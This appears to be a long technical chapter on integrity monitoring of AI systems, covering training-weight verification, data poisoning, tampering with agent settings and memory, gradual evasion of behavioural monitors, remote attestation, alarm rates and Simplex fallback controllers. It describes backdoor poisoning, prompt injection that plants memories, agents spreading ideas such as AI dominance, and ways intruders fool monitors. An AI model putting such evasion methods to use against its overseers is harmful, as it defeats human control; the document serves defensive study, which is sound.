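Training changes a model's weights at every step, so there is "no stable reference hash" to check them against, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) write in *AI Integrity*. They suggest making training exactly repeatable, so that an auditor can rerun part of it and compare the results. They also suggest saving the weights, data and settings from every step, but expect this to need too much storage.

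At two bytes per weight, one copy of a model with seven billion weights takes up 14 gigabytes. Saving a copy at each of 100,000 training steps would need 1.4 million gigabytes, while saving one every 1,000 steps would need only 1,400. An auditor could then start from one saved copy, repeat the next 1,000 steps with the recorded data and check whether the result matches the next copy. If an attacker had altered the weights during one of the 100 stretches between copies, repeating five stretches at random would have a 5% chance of finding the change. This check requires training to give exactly the same result twice, which is difficult because of the rounding differences described earlier.

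A repeated run would also reproduce the effect of poisoned training data, because the calculation itself would be correct. Banerjee and Aarne cite a study by Anthropic researchers in which 250 malicious documents, containing about 287,000 tokens in total, were enough to plant a hidden trigger in models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. If a filter removed 99.9% of poisoned text, an attacker would have to supply 1,000 times as much, or 287 million tokens. That is only 0.00029% of the 100 trillion tokens Banerjee and Aarne assume for a very large model. The estimate holds only if 250 documents would also be enough for a model far larger than those in the study.

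Banerjee and Aarne worry more about an attacker who replaces the whole model with a poisoned one than about one who edits the weights directly. They recommend signing the saved copies and verifying them at each stage of development. They expect developers to notice direct edits, because random changes to the weights suddenly raise the model's error. That is true of crude damage, but a careful edit can leave ordinary performance almost intact, as the altered Qwen model shows.

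A robot that learns at work has the same problem for as long as it runs. One solution is to train a separate copy. The robot in the warehouse keeps fixed weights, which a monitor can hash as usual, while the copy learns from the day's recordings. Engineers then test the copy, sign it and install it as an update. The robot learns more slowly this way, but its weights always have a valid reference.

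### An agent's instructions and memory

A language-model agent has some files that should change only when its owner decides, such as its instructions, permissions and tool descriptions. It also has a memory that it is supposed to add to. The owner can sign the fixed files like any other release, and a monitor can compare them with the manifest whenever the agent starts. The agent should not be able to edit the fixed files.

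Attackers have already targeted these files. Sonar's *Mini Shai-Hulud targets AI coding agents* describes a worm that spread through software packages and altered a settings file of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. At the start of every session, the new setting ran a hidden program that collected passwords and other secrets from more than 130 file locations. Mitiga's *AI Agent Supply-Chain Malware in Instruction Files* (2026) reports settings that sent an agent's traffic through an attacker's server and settings that bypassed its permissions. Checking the settings against a signed manifest before each session would expose changes like these, unless the owner had approved them by mistake.

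NVIDIA is experimenting with signatures for "skills", which are folders of instructions that teach an agent to use a particular tool. The signature covers every file in the folder, but NVIDIA's example command for verifying it includes an option to ignore unsigned files. With that option, the check would still pass if someone added a file of hostile instructions, and the agent might read it.

Memory needs a different kind of check, because no one can sign its contents in advance. The invoice agent might note that a supplier has changed its bank account. A monitor can require each note to come with its author, the time and the source of the information, and can link the notes in a chain:

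new value = hash(previous value, author, time, source, text)

If an intruder later changes the account number in the third note, the third value and every value after it will change. Help Net Security's *Asqav* (2026) describes a free tool that links records of an agent's actions this way and also signs and timestamps each one. The same method would work for notes.

If an intruder deletes the latest notes, the shorter chain is still valid, so the chain alone does not reveal the deletion. The monitor therefore has to keep a copy of the latest value where the intruder cannot change it. That copy also reveals whether an intruder has rewritten a note and recomputed all the values after it.

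The agent still has to be able to correct its mistakes, which it can do by adding a new note that replaces an old one without erasing it. If the company has to delete personal data, it can erase the text of a note and keep the text's hash, as long as the chain was built from that hash.

Recording who made a change is difficult when the user, the agent and other programs share an account. Researchers at Cisco built a software package that overwrote Claude Code's memory files for every project on a computer when the user let the agent install it. The altered agent then recommended storing a secret key directly in shared source code. The package ran under the user's account, so the operating system would have recorded the user as the author. Anthropic responded by moving memories out of the system prompt, the instructions with the most authority over the model. It also told Cisco that it treats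 programs running under the user's account as trusted, and that these may change memories and settings. For a monitor to tell such a program from the agent, the agent would need its own account or signing key.

Correctly identifying a note's author may not be enough, because an attacker can persuade the agent to write the note. In a 60-day review of links in emails, Microsoft (2026) found 50 prompts from 31 companies designed to do this. Many were behind buttons labelled "Summarize with AI", which opened the user's assistant with a prefilled request for a summary that also told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. These were attempts, and their effectiveness varied between assistants. Such a note would look legitimate if its record named only the user as the source, but including the link would show where the request came from.

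Agents can also pass unwanted notes to each other. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which six agents worked on a coding project and one was instructed to spread an idea, such as devotion to whales or the belief that AI should dominate humans. That agent could only send messages, but others adopted the idea and wrote it into their own memory files. Harmful ideas spread less well than harmless ones, and three of the six models tested did not adopt the belief in AI dominance. A brief warning in the agents' instructions stopped almost all the spread.

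Each of those notes had a legitimate author and an unbroken history. A monitor would have to evaluate the text itself, or the owner would have to limit what a note can do. For example, the invoice agent's payment limits belong in the signed permissions, and the payment system should enforce them whatever the agent's memory contains.

### When normal behaviour changes

Behavioural profiles also go out of date. The invoice agent gets new suppliers and tools, and the robot's wheels wear down. An old profile then causes false alarms, like those Abbasi and colleagues' detector raised for unfamiliar tools.

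For a planned update, the manufacturer can record the new behaviour on test robots and include a new profile in the signed release. For gradual changes, the monitor could relearn the profile automatically from recent behaviour, but an attacker can then shift the profile a little at a time.

Suppose the invoice agent normally opens 100 supplier records a day, and the monitor raises an alarm if the agent exceeds its daily average by more than 20%. At the end of each week, the monitor resets the average to that week's. An attacker who controls the agent could make it open 19% more records each week without setting off the alarm. The table compares this monitor with a slower one, whose new average is 90% of the old average plus 10% of the latest week's.

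| Week | Records a day without an alarm, full relearning | Records a day without an alarm, slow relearning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 119 | 119 |
| 4 | 201 | 126 |
| 8 | 402 | 136 |
| 14 | 1,142 | 152 |

A monitor that relearns slowly limits the attacker but takes longer to adapt to real changes. If the company grew and the agent legitimately needed 150 records a day, the slow monitor would raise false alarms for seven weeks and the fast monitor for one week.

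Benjamin Rubinstein and colleagues demonstrated a gradual attack of this kind in 2009, using recorded traffic from Abilene, an American research network. Their detector learned the usual pattern of traffic between the network's sites and relearned it every week, leaving out any traffic it had flagged. The simulated attacker added junk traffic to one route, slowly increasing it each week. The detector came to accept large swings on that route as normal and then missed many more of the attacks that flooded it with traffic. A detector that gave less weight to extreme values when learning was much harder to mislead.

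Attackers have less influence when they control only part of the data. Suppose they supply a share s of it, and the monitor discards anything further than a distance r from the average. The attacker's data pull the average away while the normal data pull it back, and the two balance when:

shift = r × s / (1 − s)

An attacker who controls 10% of the data can move the average by about 0.11r, and one who controls half can move it by r. Marius Kloft and Pavel Laskov proved limits of this kind in 2012 and confirmed them on recorded web traffic. In the invoice example, the attacker controls the whole daily total, so there is no legitimate data to offset the shift.

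Engineers can also test each new profile on data held back from learning. This data should include normal runs from a trusted period and examples of behaviour that must always raise an alarm. If one example is an agent that opens 300 records in a day, the fully relearned profile would fail after the sixth week, because its alarm limit would have risen to 341. The slow profile would take almost a year to fail, because its limit rises by only about 2% a week. The test finds only changes that resemble one of the examples.

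A person can approve each new profile before the monitor uses it, but may miss a gradual change if they compare each week only with the one before. They would see a rise of 19% every time and might accept it as growth. A comparison with the original profile would show after six weeks that the agent was opening almost three times as many records, and someone could then check whether the company had gained that many suppliers.

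## What protects the monitor itself?

A monitor is software too, and on the warehouse robot it may run on the same computer as the program it checks. An intruder who controls that computer can alter the monitor so that it never raises an alarm, or replace its reference with values computed from the altered system. Without changing either, they can also send the operator a false report that nothing is wrong.

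Thomas, Schmalz and colleagues (2026) found in *Designing Trustworthy Layered Attestations* that an intruder who corrupts the Linux kernel can switch off IMA, the kernel's own file check. With IMA off, the intruder could replace the program that inspects the kernel with a dummy that always reports good results.

### Where the monitor runs

A monitor inside the robot's control program can see every decision before it reaches the motors, but anyone who takes over the program also takes over the monitor. Running the monitor as a separate program helps a little. *Runtime Verification for Trustworthy Computing* (Abela, Colombo and colleagues, 2023) describes a monitor run in a container, which limits the files and processes that programs can reach. This protects the monitor from malware running under an ordinary account, but not from an intruder who controls the kernel, because the kernel enforces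 the separation. The container added about 0.02% to the running time of a chat program, though the test included long pauses to imitate a human user.

The next step is to put the monitor out of the kernel's reach. Thomas and colleagues check the kernel with a tool called LKIM. Older versions ran in a separate virtual machine (a simulated computer) and read the kernel's memory from there, so even a sophisticated intruder in the kernel could not falsify what LKIM read. The current version relies on the kernel to supply the information, because there are now many competing kinds of virtual machine and Linux often runs without one.

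A monitor on another machine is safe from an intruder who controls only the robot. However, it has only the data the robot sends and what it can measure directly, for example with a camera on the warehouse ceiling. Mittelsteadt (2021) proposed in *AI Verification* that a sensor attached to a military drone could measure the electromagnetic radiation its computer gives off while running code, as a way to check compliance with arms treaties. A change in the pattern could reveal altered software, though the signals are too garbled to show which algorithms are running.

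| Where the monitor runs | What it can see | What an attacker must control to defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| In the control program | The program's data and decisions | The program |
| In the operating system | Every program's files, memory and system calls | The kernel |
| In isolated hardware or a separate virtual machine | Any memory it has permission to read, including the kernel's | The hardware or software that enforces the isolation |
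| On another machine | Reports it receives and its own measurements | That machine, or the source of the reports |

### Measured boot

Isolation does not help much if the computer started with altered software. Measured boot records what the computer loads, with each stage hashing the next before running it. On Thomas and colleagues' Linux computer, the firmware hashes a small starter program, which hashes the boot loader. The boot loader then hashes the kernel and the first files it needs. Finally, a script hashes the rules for file checks and access control before they take effect.

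Each stage passes its hashes to a security chip called a Trusted Platform Module. The chip has registers that software can change only by submitting a hash, which the chip then hashes together with the register's old value. This forms a chain like C-FLAT's record of a program's path. The registers used here reset only when the power goes off.

Suppose an intruder replaces the robot's kernel on disk. At the next start, the boot loader, which is still genuine, adds the altered kernel's hash to the register before that kernel runs. The altered kernel can't remove that hash. It can only add more hashes, and finding one that brings the register to the expected value is infeasible.

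Measured boot does not stop the altered kernel from running, so someone still has to examine the registers. Nothing earlier in the chain checks the firmware, so an attacker who rewrites it can report whatever hashes they like. The registers also record only how the robot started, so they stay the same if an intruder alters the kernel in memory three weeks later.

### One remote attestation

In remote attestation, another computer requests evidence about the robot and decides whether to trust it. A server in the warehouse might do this before each shift:

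1. The server sends the robot a random number that it has never used before.
2. The robot collects measurements, such as the chip's register values, hashes of its program files and the result of a kernel check.
3. The security chip signs the measurements and the random number with a private key that never leaves the chip unencrypted.
4. The server verifies the signature, confirms that the number is the one it sent, and compares the measurements with its reference.
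5. If everything matches, the server sends the robot something it needs, such as the day's orders or the key that decrypts its weights.

Without the random number, an intruder could record a good answer and send it again later. Thomas and colleagues also set the chip to use the signing key only while its registers hold the expected start-up values. When they altered each measured item in turn and restarted the computer, the key was unavailable every time. However, updating any of these items requires a new key.

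The server also needs to know that it is connected to the machine that produced the evidence. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that researchers found attackers can redirect some attested connections to a compromised machine.

### Why the order of measurement matters

Thomas and colleagues tested their design on a computer that passes email from a restricted network to a more open one. Four programs receive, rewrite, filter and send each message, and the kernel's access rules prevent a message from skipping a stage. A fresh copy of each program handles every message, so a malicious email that takes over one copy cannot affect the next message. The kernel cannot restart for every message, so LKIM repeatedly checks the kernel's code and tables.

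A corrupted kernel can falsify the measurements of everything that runs on it. Suppose an intruder controls the kernel, and the monitor hashes the filter's settings before it uses LKIM to check the kernel. The intruder leaves the genuine settings in place for the hash, swaps in altered ones immediately afterwards, and repairs the kernel before LKIM checks it. Both measurements look normal, but the filter now lets the wrong messages through.

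If the monitor checks the kernel first, the intruder has to repair the kernel before that check and corrupt it again before the monitor hashes the settings. Thomas and colleagues assume that corrupting a kernel takes longer than repairing one, so they measure each part before the parts that depend on it. A full attestation took 5.48 seconds on average, and the kernel check took 5.05 of those seconds, which leaves the intruder very little time to corrupt the kernel again.

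With an attestation every 15 seconds, the computer processed 1.3% fewer emails over ten minutes. In other tests, a web server handled 2% fewer requests and compiling the Linux kernel took 2.3% longer. These slowdowns are small, considering that an attestation was in progress more than a third of the time. But the team used a four-core desktop computer and imitated the security chip in software. A robot's computer with less spare capacity might slow down more.

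The system exposed a malicious kernel module and detected every altered program that the attacker had not changed back. The team also used software to search for any sequence of corruptions and repairs that would escape detection. The search found successful attacks when it placed no limits on the attacker. It found none once the team excluded attackers who alter the firmware, corrupt the system during an attestation, or exploit how the kernel and LKIM depend on each other.

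The last exclusion is the most worrying, because it covers an intruder who has studied the monitor. IMA checks that LKIM is genuine, and LKIM checks the kernel, which includes IMA. An intruder who corrupts both can make each report that the other is intact.

The signing key has a related weakness. A program must present a secret to the chip to get a signature, and a corrupted kernel can read that secret. An intruder could then keep requesting signatures after repairing the kernel. Thomas and colleagues recommend changing Linux so that the chip can identify the program making each request.

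They also suggest using the privilege levels on some AMD processors to separate LKIM from the kernel. LKIM could read the kernel's memory but not change it, and the kernel would have no access to LKIM's memory. They have not built this version.

### The MITRE framework

AMD's privilege levels are part of a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area of memory that the processor isolates and encrypts so that even the computer's owner cannot read it. If the company with the invoice agent runs its own language model on a rented cloud machine, a TEE can stop the cloud provider's staff from copying or altering the weights in memory. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes a design that releases the key to an encrypted model only after the machine passes attestation.

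A TEE does not protect the software inside it from malicious input. Thomas and colleagues point out that Linux in a TEE is as vulnerable to such attacks as Linux outside one. If a malicious email lets an attacker take over the agent's program, the attacker is inside the TEE too.

A trusted execution environment (TEE) usually undergoes attestation once, at start-up. *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments* (Spina, Warner and colleagues, 2026) proposes repeating attestation for as long as the system runs. MITRE (2026) released the draft for public comment on 16 July with the University of Kansas and the companies Fr0ntierX and Invary. The draft divides the evidence into three layers.

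| Layer | What it covers | Main time of checking | Possible verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform | Whether the TEE is genuine, its firmware and the start-up hashes | At start-up | Pass or fail |
| Image | Hashes and signatures of the operating system, applications and model files | At start-up and when an application starts | Pass or fail |
| Runtime | The kernel's tables and modules, new processes, network connections and system calls | Every 60 seconds by default | Pass, alert or fail |

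If any layer fails, the overall verdict is a failure, and the machine immediately loses access to anything that required a pass. If a layer raises an alert but none fails, the overall verdict is an alert, and the machine keeps its access. If a machine has eight graphics processors, each with its own trusted execution environment (TEE), a failure in any one of them fails the whole machine. Operators can decide what counts as a failure within a layer, but they cannot change how the verdicts combine.

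Layers that the operator has not switched on do not count, so a machine can pass without any runtime evidence. The operator has to publish which layers are active, and a pass means little to anyone who doesn't check that list.

The draft treats a model's weights as data and does not have them hashed at start-up, because the files can exceed 100 gigabytes. Instead, the operator stores them with authenticated encryption, which makes decryption fail if anyone has altered the encrypted file. Someone who holds the key could still encrypt altered weights correctly, but the draft also requires the model publisher to sign a list of the weights and settings.

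The monitor checks guardrails, such as the model's standing instructions and content filters, by hashing their settings files as they load. This would reveal that someone had deleted a rule against paying unknown suppliers, but not that a cleverly worded email had persuaded the model to ignore it. The draft leaves such prompt attacks to other defences. The monitor also compares the system calls and network connections of the processes that run the model with a behavioural profile, and checks that the model retrieves documents only from approved sources.

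None of these runtime controls rereads the weights, so detecting a bit flip in memory still requires one of the weight checks or test inputs described earlier.

### Gaps in the draft

Spina and colleagues acknowledge several other gaps, including one created by Linux debugging features that let a privileged program attach its own code to almost any kernel function. An intruder can use these features to redirect the kernel without changing the tables or the module list that the draft's basic checks cover. A monitor can list these attachments and compare them with an expected list. The draft recommends this for thorough checks and requires monitors that don't do it to disclose the gap.

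At the application level, an attacker who stays within the behavioural profile will not raise an alarm, as in Wagner and Soto's mimicry attack. The monitor tracks which connections a program makes but normally not what it sends over them, so an intruder could smuggle out data in the names of websites the program looks up. File hashes may also miss Python scripts, as can happen under IMA's standard policy.

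The largest gap for an AI control system is in checking the model's decisions. The draft leaves model drift, a change in the statistical pattern of a model's outputs, to outside monitoring tools and does not yet define how those tools should report their findings. A machine could pass every check in the draft while its model made steadily worse decisions.

The defences are also largely untested. MITRE's *Annex C Threat Model* (2026), a companion to the draft, lists testing them on a working system as future work.

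Two of the companies that helped write the draft have a commercial interest in it. According to MITRE's *Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation*, Fr0ntierX develops a platform for running cloud software in TEEs, and Invary provides technology for checking running kernels. In *Continuous Remote Attestation for the AI Era*, Invary invites readers to see how its technology implements the runtime layer. The draft's most thorough kernel check needs a "specialized runtime integrity service", and Invary's service is listed as an example in the threat model.

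The draft endorses no product, and the need for kernel checks is real. But Thomas and colleagues' study is not independent support, because three of its seven authors also worked on the draft, one of them listed there under Invary.

### False and missing reports

In the draft, a program inside or next to the TEE compares the evidence with the reference, and only its signed verdict leaves the machine. This keeps private data on the machine and avoids sending gigabytes of kernel memory over the network every minute. But the company cannot repeat the comparison itself. It receives the verdicts through a component called the publisher, and an attacker who controls the publisher might try to forge, replay or withhold them.

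Each report includes a signature that covers the machine's identity, the verdict, the time and a counter. The signing key stays in a protected environment, and the hardware's evidence includes a fingerprint of the key so that the company can verify that the key is kept there. The counter goes up with every report, and the company rejects any report whose counter is not higher than the last, so an attacker can't resend an earlier passing report. The counter resets after a restart, so the company then has to attest the machine from scratch.

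Signatures and counters cannot make a compromised publisher report a failure. The draft therefore treats a lack of reports as a failure and recommends a limit of two reporting intervals, or two minutes at the default setting. This limits how long an attacker can hide a failure by blocking reports, but it also lets them take a machine out of service by cutting its connection. Under the same rule, the warehouse robot would be treated as failed if it spent two minutes in a corner without a wireless signal.

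The draft also calls for a public log that accepts new entries but does not let anyone change or delete old ones. If the publisher reports a pass when the log shows a failure, anyone who compares the two can catch the false report. This helps only if someone makes that comparison and the publisher cannot also keep the failure out of the log.

These measures all protect a verdict after the comparison. If an intruder loosens the comparison program's thresholds, the program will sign passing verdicts for an altered machine. The draft recommends including a hash of the program's settings in the image evidence. It allows the program to run either in a container beside the application or at a higher privilege level. Containers normally share a kernel, so an intruder who controls the kernel could probably tamper with the program if it runs in a container, but not if it runs at the higher privilege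 level.

A robot that is often offline can keep a log that lets an auditor detect tampering later. Abela and colleagues propose filling a separate security device with random bytes before the robot starts work and storing a copy elsewhere. For each log entry, the device uses the next few bytes as a key to compute a check value, then overwrites them. An intruder who arrives at noon cannot forge the morning's entries because the device has already overwritten their keys. An auditor can use the stored copy to verify those entries. The intruder can still make the robot log false events from noon onwards. In 2023 the team was still building this system for robots.

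### Hardware, keys and references

The root of trust is the part that no other check covers. In these designs it is mainly the processor or security chip, which signs evidence with a key that the manufacturer built in or certified. If the chip is flawed or someone extracts the key, forged evidence will look genuine. In its threat model, MITRE accepts this risk and leaves protection against physical attacks to the cloud provider's security staff. That is reasonable for a locked data centre but much less so for a robot that anyone in the warehouse can touch.

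A company may also depend on whoever verifies the chip's signature. Some cloud providers verify it for their customers and return a signed result. A dishonest or hacked service could approve evidence that should be rejected. The company can avoid this risk by checking the signature directly against the chip maker's published keys. For graphics processors, it may instead have to rely on a verification service that the chip maker runs.

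Help Net Security's *Linux Foundation takes on TRACE, a hardware-backed runtime evidence specification* (2026) reports on a standard record of the software an AI agent ran, the policies that applied and the tools it used. The Linux Foundation took over the specification in August 2026 so that no single vendor would control it. AMD and Intel helped develop it. An open format makes evidence easier to compare, but anyone who relies on a record from an AMD or Intel chip still has to trust the chip.

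Software signing keys and release systems need the same trust, as the TanStack attack showed.

In the MITRE draft, the platform's vendor supplies the reference values for the kernel, the operating system and the monitoring programs, and the customer supplies those for its own applications. The customer cannot override the vendor's values, so a dishonest administrator cannot approve an altered kernel. But if the vendor makes a mistake or suffers a break-in, every customer receives bad reference values.

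The computer that judges the evidence could be compromised too. Thomas and colleagues suggest using it for nothing else and restarting it regularly. At each restart, an administrator would run a script to check the hashes of the computer's programs.

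## How often should checks run, and what should follow an alarm?

A monitor that rereads the weights takes memory bandwidth from the model it protects, so the time between checks depends partly on how much bandwidth the operator will give up. Consider a language model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each, or 140 gigabytes in all, in memory that delivers 3.35 terabytes a second. With 1% of that bandwidth, a monitor can read 33.5 gigabytes a second:

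140 / 33.5 = about 4.2 seconds per pass

Reading the weights takes 4.2 seconds, but hashing them would take 19 minutes at the SHA-256 speed that Wang and colleagues measured in the BridgeHammer study. To finish in 4.2 seconds, the monitor needs a much faster method, such as ModelShield's parallel hashing.

### From interval to detection delay

A monitor that runs passes back to back checks each block of weights every 4.2 seconds. A change can happen at any point in that cycle, so the monitor finds it after 2.1 seconds on average and 4.2 seconds at worst. At one pass a minute, the default in the MITRE draft, the average delay is 30 seconds and the longest is a minute. If a single hash covers all the weights, the monitor gets a result only at the end of the pass, which can add as much as 4.2 seconds to these delays.

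The alarm also has to reach someone. *ERASMUS* (Carpent, Rattanavipanon and Tsudik, 2017) describes devices that measure their own memory on a schedule and store the results until a server collects them. Each result includes the time, a hash and a keyed check, so malware on the device can delete results but cannot forge them, and the server will detect the gap. If a robot measures itself every minute and the server collects the results every ten minutes, tampering takes 5.5 minutes on average to reach the server, half the sum of the two intervals, and 11 minutes at most. Measuring twice as often would cut the average by only 15 seconds, while collecting twice as often would cut it by two and a half minutes.

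### Changes that disappear between checks

If an attacker raises the robot's speed limit for 15 seconds and the monitor checks the settings once a minute, it will miss the change three times out of four. An attacker who knows the schedule can avoid detection every time. Carpent and colleagues suggest checking at irregular intervals, which makes such an attack harder to plan, though some changes will still fall between checks by chance.

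Checking often enough to catch malware that erases itself can take up most of a chip's processing time. De Oliveira Nunes, Rattanavipanon and colleagues (2020), in *On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation*, give the example of a small chip that takes 3.6 million clock cycles, about half a second, to check four kilobytes of program memory. If malware needed one million cycles to get in, do its work and erase itself, the chip would have to run its normal program for less than a million cycles between checks, and checking would take up almost 80% of its time.

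Their solution is hardware that records the time of the last write to program memory. Software cannot alter this record, and the chip includes it in its attestation. If the last write is more recent than the last authorised update, the server detects that something changed, even if the original code is back in place.

The same method might work for the robot's weights, since nothing should write to them between updates. However, the hardware detects changes by monitoring write commands, and both Rowhammer and radiation can alter data without a write command to that data. De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues exclude attacks that cause hardware faults.

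Malware can also move during a check. If the monitor reads memory in a fixed order, the malware can copy itself into a block the monitor has already read. Older designs prevent this by pausing every other program during the check, which could leave a robot's motors without control.

*SMARM+* (Laohajirapan and Rattanavipanon, 2026) studies a method called SMARM, which reads memory blocks in a secret random order and lets other programs run between readings. The attacker's best strategy is to move the malware to a new block after each reading. With n blocks, the malware escapes each reading with probability 1 − 1/n and a whole pass with probability (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, which is about 37% when n is large. The chance of escaping seven passes in a row is less than 0.1%.

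Smaller blocks shorten the pauses for the other programs, but the chip then needs more protected storage for the order of the blocks. Laohajirapan and Rattanavipanon reduce this storage, but their method takes extra time and energy.

An operator can also run checks before specific actions instead of on a schedule. The cache check by Yamamoto and Matsuura runs when a request is about to reuse the data, so a single flipped bit can affect at most one batch of requests, however long the data stay in memory. A monitor could similarly check the invoice agent's permissions just before each payment.

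### Random spot checks

A monitor can save time by checking a random sample of blocks. Ateniese, Burns and colleagues use this method in *Remote Data Checking Using Provable Data Possession* to let a customer verify that a remote server still has the customer's files without downloading them.

If a fraction f of the blocks has changed, one random sample misses the change with probability 1 − f. For k independent samples:

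chance of detection = 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

| Samples | One block in 100 altered | One block in 1,000 altered |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 460 | 99% | 37% |
| 4,600 | Over 99.99% | 99% |

The number of samples needed depends on the fraction of the weights that has been altered, not on the size of the model. If the 140 gigabytes of weights are divided into blocks of 4,000 bytes, there are 35 million blocks, and checking 4,600 of them means reading only 18 megabytes. This small check can reveal that someone has replaced the weights file or that a large part of it is corrupt.

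Spot checks remain poor at finding a few chosen bit flips. If the monitor took 4,600 new random samples every second, it would need about two hours on average to find a single altered block. Reading the blocks in order at the same speed would find it in about an hour on average and two hours at most, because the monitor would not read any block twice. A full pass in a secret random order is just as fast and harder for an attacker to predict.

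### Why most alarms can be false

More frequent checks also produce more false alarms. Suppose a company has 1,000 warehouse robots and checks the behaviour of each one every minute. That is 1.44 million checks a day, and a false alarm rate of 0.1% produces about 1,440 false alarms. If there is one real change a day, and the monitor checks it once with a detection rate of 99%, the share of alarms that are real is:

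0.99 / (0.99 + 1,440) = about 1 in 1,450

This is the base-rate problem. The monitor is right in 99.9% of checks on unaltered robots, but there are so many of these checks that false alarms far outnumber the real one. For half the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to be about one in 1.45 million.

Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), worked through a similar example for a small office network with a million log records and two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records. Even if the detector caught every intrusion, only 66% of its alarms would be real at a false alarm rate of one in 100,000, and about 2% at one in 1,000. The detection rate mattered much less. Lowering it from 100% to 70% at the lower false alarm rate reduced the share of real alarms only from 66% to 58%.

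Axelsson expected operators to start ignoring a detector long before its alarms were 98% false. Studies of people running power stations and factories suggested that most would stop trusting an alarm that was wrong half the time, though nobody had tested this with computer security staff.

The calculation for the robots assumes the monitor has only one chance to detect the change. If altered weights stay in memory for an hour and affect the robot's behaviour throughout, the monitor could raise about 60 alarms on the same robot. Someone looking at the whole fleet would notice that cluster, unless heavy loads or worn wheels were causing similar clusters on other robots.

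### Confirming an alarm with a second check

A second check can remove most of the false alarms. Suppose the company adds a check with the same error rates that uses different evidence, and acts only when both raise an alarm. If their errors are independent, the 1,440 false alarms fall to 1.44 a day. The detection rate falls only from 99% to about 98%, and roughly two in five confirmed alarms are real.

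Independence matters a great deal here. The number of false alarms that remain is:

first check's false alarms × chance that the second check is also wrong in those cases

Suppose heavy boxes tend to trigger false alarms in both checks, so that the second gives a false alarm in 20% of the cases where the first does. The second check would then confirm 288 false alarms a day, and only about one confirmed alarm in 295 would be real. Its overall false alarm rate may still be 0.1%, so testing it separately would not reveal the problem.

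Checks can also miss the same problem. Two behavioural checks that use the same wheel sensor will both miss a change that the sensor does not register. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating critical engineering work, reports that the nuclear industry's main worry about shared failures is a software fault in identical copies, as on Ariane 5. The established defence is to use different designs.

For the warehouse robot, a good second check after a behavioural alarm is to hash the code and weights, because a heavy box cannot change the hash. This would take about a minute per robot.

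However, the company should not dismiss an alarm just because the hash matches, since a hostile sign or a false sensor reading may have caused it. If the company requires both checks to agree, it will catch only the changes that both can detect.

### Choosing a response

An alarm can lead to several responses, and a system can use more than one.

| Response | Main benefit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
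| Log the alarm | Costs almost nothing | The altered system keeps acting |
| Repeat the check | Filters out many false alarms and brief faults | Takes time, and the change may disappear first |
| Reload a clean copy | Removes altered code or weights | Does not repair a defective chip or keep an intruder out |
| Switch to a simpler controller | Keeps the machine under control | Usually cannot do the whole job |
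| Stop | Prevents further harmful movements or payments | Dangerous if the machine needs constant control |

The response to an alarm that is probably false should take little staff time or driving time. If someone spent 15 minutes inspecting a robot after each of the 1,440 daily alarms, the company would need 45 people working eight-hour shifts. If each robot instead drove slowly for a minute while the monitor hashed its weights, the fleet would lose the equivalent of less than 24 of its 24,000 daily driving hours. Confirmed alarms are rare enough to justify stopping the robot and sending someone to look.

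The robot should slow down before the second check starts, because at full speed it would travel 90 metres during a one-minute check.

*LM-Fix* responds to faults in language models in stages. When its test detects a fault, it clears the processor's cache and repeats the test, which is enough if the wrong value was only in the cache. If the fault remains, it repairs the weights and answers the user's request again. If faults keep returning, it alerts an administrator.

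Automatic stops can also help an attacker. If one alarm stopped all 1,000 robots, someone who could flip a single bit in one of them could shut down the warehouse. Stopping only the affected robot is better, unless others show the same change.

### The Simplex architecture

A robot's neural network is too complex for engineers to prove that it will always act safely, but they may be able to prove this for a much simpler controller. In the Simplex architecture, the complex controller normally runs the machine, and a monitor switches to the simple one before the machine reaches a state from which the simple controller could not recover. *GURU* credits the design to a 2001 paper by Sha and notes its use in aircraft and spacecraft. The simple controller only has to keep the machine safe and, as *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out, does not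 have to do the same job as the complex one.

In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) tested this on a wheeled rover that a neural network steered along a corridor. One computer ran two isolated virtual machines. The neural network ran on one, which had internet access. The monitor and simple controller ran on the other, which had no internet access and controlled the motors.

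The monitor used a laser scanner to measure the distance to walls and obstacles. As the rover approached one, the simple controller limited its speed to 1.5 metres a second, then to 1, and then stopped it. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor triggered a stop within the scanner's 100-millisecond cycle. A person then had to acknowledge the stop before the network could drive again.

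The team also simulated tampering by doubling the network's speed commands, which raised its top speed from 1 to 2 metres a second. The rover started to weave, but the simple controller slowed it near the walls, and the rover completed the 20-metre course without a collision or a safety stop. The test was mild, and Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that it might not count as a real cyberattack. Still, the speed limits worked without anyone detecting the altered commands, which is a useful property of the design.

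The same team used Simplex to balance a pendulum upright on a motorised arm. Their monitor combines the pendulum's angles and speeds into one number. This number is 0 when the pendulum is perfectly balanced and 1 at the edge of the region where the simple controller is sure to recover it. The monitor switches to the simple controller when the number reaches 1 and back to the neural network when it falls below 0.1. The gap between the two thresholds prevents constant switching.

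The researchers acknowledge that, under this rule, one bad command could push the pendulum beyond recovery before the next check, so the monitor should test the predicted next state instead of the current one. They left this test out because little spare computing time was available, and the problem never occurred in their experiments.

Switching back to the network is also riskier after tampering. The network can safely take over again after a push once the pendulum is balanced, but if someone has altered its weights, they may still be wrong at that point. In the traditional design, the simple controller stays in control after a switch (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019, *Neural Simplex Architecture*). Keeping it in control is the better default after an integrity alarm, until someone has loaded and checked clean weights.

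### When stopping is dangerous

The warehouse robot can usually stop safely because it stands on its wheels. It may block an aisle, and its arm needs brakes to keep from dropping a box, but a few minutes' delay will rarely hurt anyone. The invoice agent can stop even more easily because most payments can wait an hour.

An aircraft has to keep flying until it lands, so its simple controller must at least be able to hold it steady and land it. *SLAM-Based Navigation and Fault Resilience in a Surveillance Quadcopter* (2025) simulated the failure of one of a drone's four motors in flight. The software detected the failure after 1.3 seconds on average and directed the drone to the nearest landing zone. The drone recovered in only eight of ten runs.

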